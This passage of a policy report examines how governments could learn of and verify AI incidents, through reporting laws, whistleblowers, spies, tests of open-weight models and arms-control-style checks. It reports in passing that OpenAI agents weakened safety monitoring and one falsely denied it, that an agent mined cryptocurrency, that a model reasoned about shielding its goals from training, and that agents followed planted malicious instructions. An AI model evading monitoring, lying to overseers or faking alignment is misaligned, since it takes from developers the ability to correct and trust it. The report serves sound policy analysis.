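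Domestic authorities can already compel some answers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state demanded information after a series of incidents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices, and that the complaint alleges OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are. A trial could make internal records public, so Chinese officials could read them. But it could take years, and the two sides might settle before any records came out.

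California is also preparing to use more outside auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. OpenAI supported both, while a software trade association objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready. The audits will check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. Reconstructing an accident is different work, though the same people might be able to do both.

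### Reporting laws in California, Europe and China

Domestic reporting laws make it harder for a government to claim it did not know about an incident, because they create a written record even when nobody abroad can read the reports.

| Rules | Status | Deadline for a first report | Public access | Route to a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None to single reports; yearly anonymous summaries from 2027 | Through the US federal government |
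| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No general right of access | Possible under a confidentiality arrangement |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules to 2027–28 | 2 to 15 days | No general right of access | As above |
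| China's cybersecurity incident measures | In force since November 2025 | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | No general right of access | None specified |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a high threshold for a "critical safety incident". Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The term also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a category that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. The theft of the strongest American model would not meet it either if the thief just kept the copy on a private server.

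Developers must report one kind of incident even if it harms no one. This is when a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incident in the autumn in which OpenAI's agents weakened its safety monitoring might qualify, since one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI could argue that the risk had not materially increased. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report.

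The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic would apparently not have to report incidents involving most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The California Legislature encouraged, but did not require, developers to report incidents with smaller models.

Companies file their reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services. The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public records requests. The state may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. Legislators may receive redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If a later summary counted several serious incidents in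 a year when the United States had sent no notice through the US–China channel, Beijing could ask about those incidents.

The law's public duties are easier to enforce than its confidential ones. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project noticed in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control. The group could notice this because the assessments should have been online, but incident reports are confidential, so no outside group could notice if one were missing.

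Several people want the law to cover more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and one expert suggested that costly new rules might also hold back its competitors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises California to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced further steps towards mandatory standards. New York and Illinois have also passed laws with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and New York's gives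 developers only 72 hours to report.

The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Under the code, such breaches include the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights out. Article 73 sets separate deadlines for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices. Article 78 allows European regulators to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement to protect it. The United States and China have no such arrangement with each other for AI incidents.

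China's measures cover harm to networks from software faults and human error as well as from attacks, though they are not specific to AI. An operator must report an incident that reaches the second-lowest of four grades, for example because it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Most operators report to the provincial office of the internet regulator. The operator must send a fuller account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The ROME agent's attempt to mine cryptocurrency would probably have been too small to require a report.

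If someone stole a powerful model but had not yet used it, the developer's duty to report the theft would depend on where the developer operated. California would not require a report. A developer that had signed the European code would have five days to report it. In China, the duty might depend on whether officials valued the weights at more than 5 million yuan or classed them as important data.

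### Whistleblowers, departing staff and spies

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach became public in July 2024 because two people who knew of it talked to The New York Times, not because of any sensor or reporting law.

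Whether someone discloses an incident depends partly on how many people know about it. If each person who knows independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent when 200 people know and about 5 per cent when 10 know. These figures are invented, and real employees influence one another's decisions. But as companies hand more of their monitoring to AI systems, fewer people may see the evidence of an incident.

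SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed these protections. An engineer on another team who noticed strange log entries might not qualify.

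Former employees have less to lose, but a contract may still bind them. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. Even former employees who speak frankly can describe only what happened before they left.

None of these protections covers a message to a foreign government, and an American who sent secrets to Beijing would risk prison. In practice, a rival government learns what insiders know mainly through the press. That route is much more restricted in China, where police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

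Governments therefore also rely on spies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make espionage central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that each could sabotage a rival's project to prevent it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other's project is, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect intelligence agencies to find out.

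Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this kind of progress is much harder to observe than the strategy assumes. A breakthrough may come from a new idea instead of a larger data centre, and a government with poor information may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Accidents should be even harder for spies to detect, because a source who reports on a laboratory's plans every few months could easily miss a failure that staff dealt with overnight.

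The strategy also treats spying and sabotage as steps on the same escalation ladder. A laboratory that discovered a spy would probably tighten its security, which would also make honest observation harder. Human sources are hard to replace. Between 2010 and 2012, China killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the Central Intelligence Agency's sources there, according to The New York Times. An agency with one good source inside a Chinese laboratory would be as reluctant to reveal that person as to reveal a tapped cable.

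### Tests of released models

A government can examine a model without spies if its weights are public. It can download the model, run it on its own machines, read all its written reasoning and remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its behaviour in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals.

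Public weights make it easier to look for such rare behaviour. If a model does something in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Testers with their own copy can do as many runs as their computers allow. With a closed model, the company can limit the number of runs, notice a suspicious pattern of requests, or hide part of the model's reasoning.

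American officials already test Chinese models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Chinese officials have fewer ways to test American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and do not offer their services in China. But they can read American lawsuits, leaks and incident reports, which have few Chinese equivalents.

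Tests can help check a notice. If Beijing reported that a released model had malfunctioned after a particular sequence of commands, American engineers could try the same sequence. Reproducing the malfunction would support the report, but failing to reproduce it would prove less, because the accident might have involved different software around the model or an internal version that the developer never released. Chinese developers could also stop publishing weights at any time.

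### When checking gives away too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), explain why governments often refuse the checks that would let them trust an agreement. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information against it. If *R* is the least monitoring that would reassure the rival and *T* is the most that the monitored state can tolerate, an agreement is possible only when

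*R* ≤ *T*

Their cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had to convince inspectors that it had destroyed its forbidden weapons, but feared that openness would help its enemies. The fear had some basis, since the United States used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

With AI incidents, *R* tends to be high and *T* low. To confirm that an agent attacked a hospital by accident, investigators would want to read its reasoning and commands. Those could reveal more than a notice does, including unknown software flaws and the abilities of an unreleased model. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will also run sensitive work on AI systems, and they call the conflict between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Their recommendations include keeping AI infrastructure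 away from sensitive sites where possible. Scher suggests that inspections could replace missing technology, but this would make the conflict worse, because an inspector in the building may see things unrelated to the incident.

The designs in the table try to lower *R* or raise *T*.

| Design | What the rival learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of unopened logs | That some record existed at the time | The record could be false or meaningless |
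| Selected records from a sealed log | What happened in the hours it asked about | Even a few records may reveal a secret flaw or ability |
| Investigators from a neutral country | The investigators' conclusion | They may remember, or pass on, more than they should |
| A program in a data centre that both states guard | The answer to one agreed question | Both sides must trust the program and the data |

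The last design is the data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for checking compliance with rules on computing. After an incident, the two governments might agree on a question, such as whether an agent contacted any address outside the company between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. A program would read the sealed log, answer yes or no, and delete its copy. Each question could test one statement in the incident notice, which could serve as the kind of declaration that Baker and colleagues want states to check.

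Even with only yes-or-no answers, a rival could locate a particular server or software flaw, because twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one item from about a million. The two governments would need to limit the number of questions and require each one to concern something in the notice. These rules would prevent broad searches for unreported incidents, but a government could still check the times, addresses and number of agents in a report it had received.
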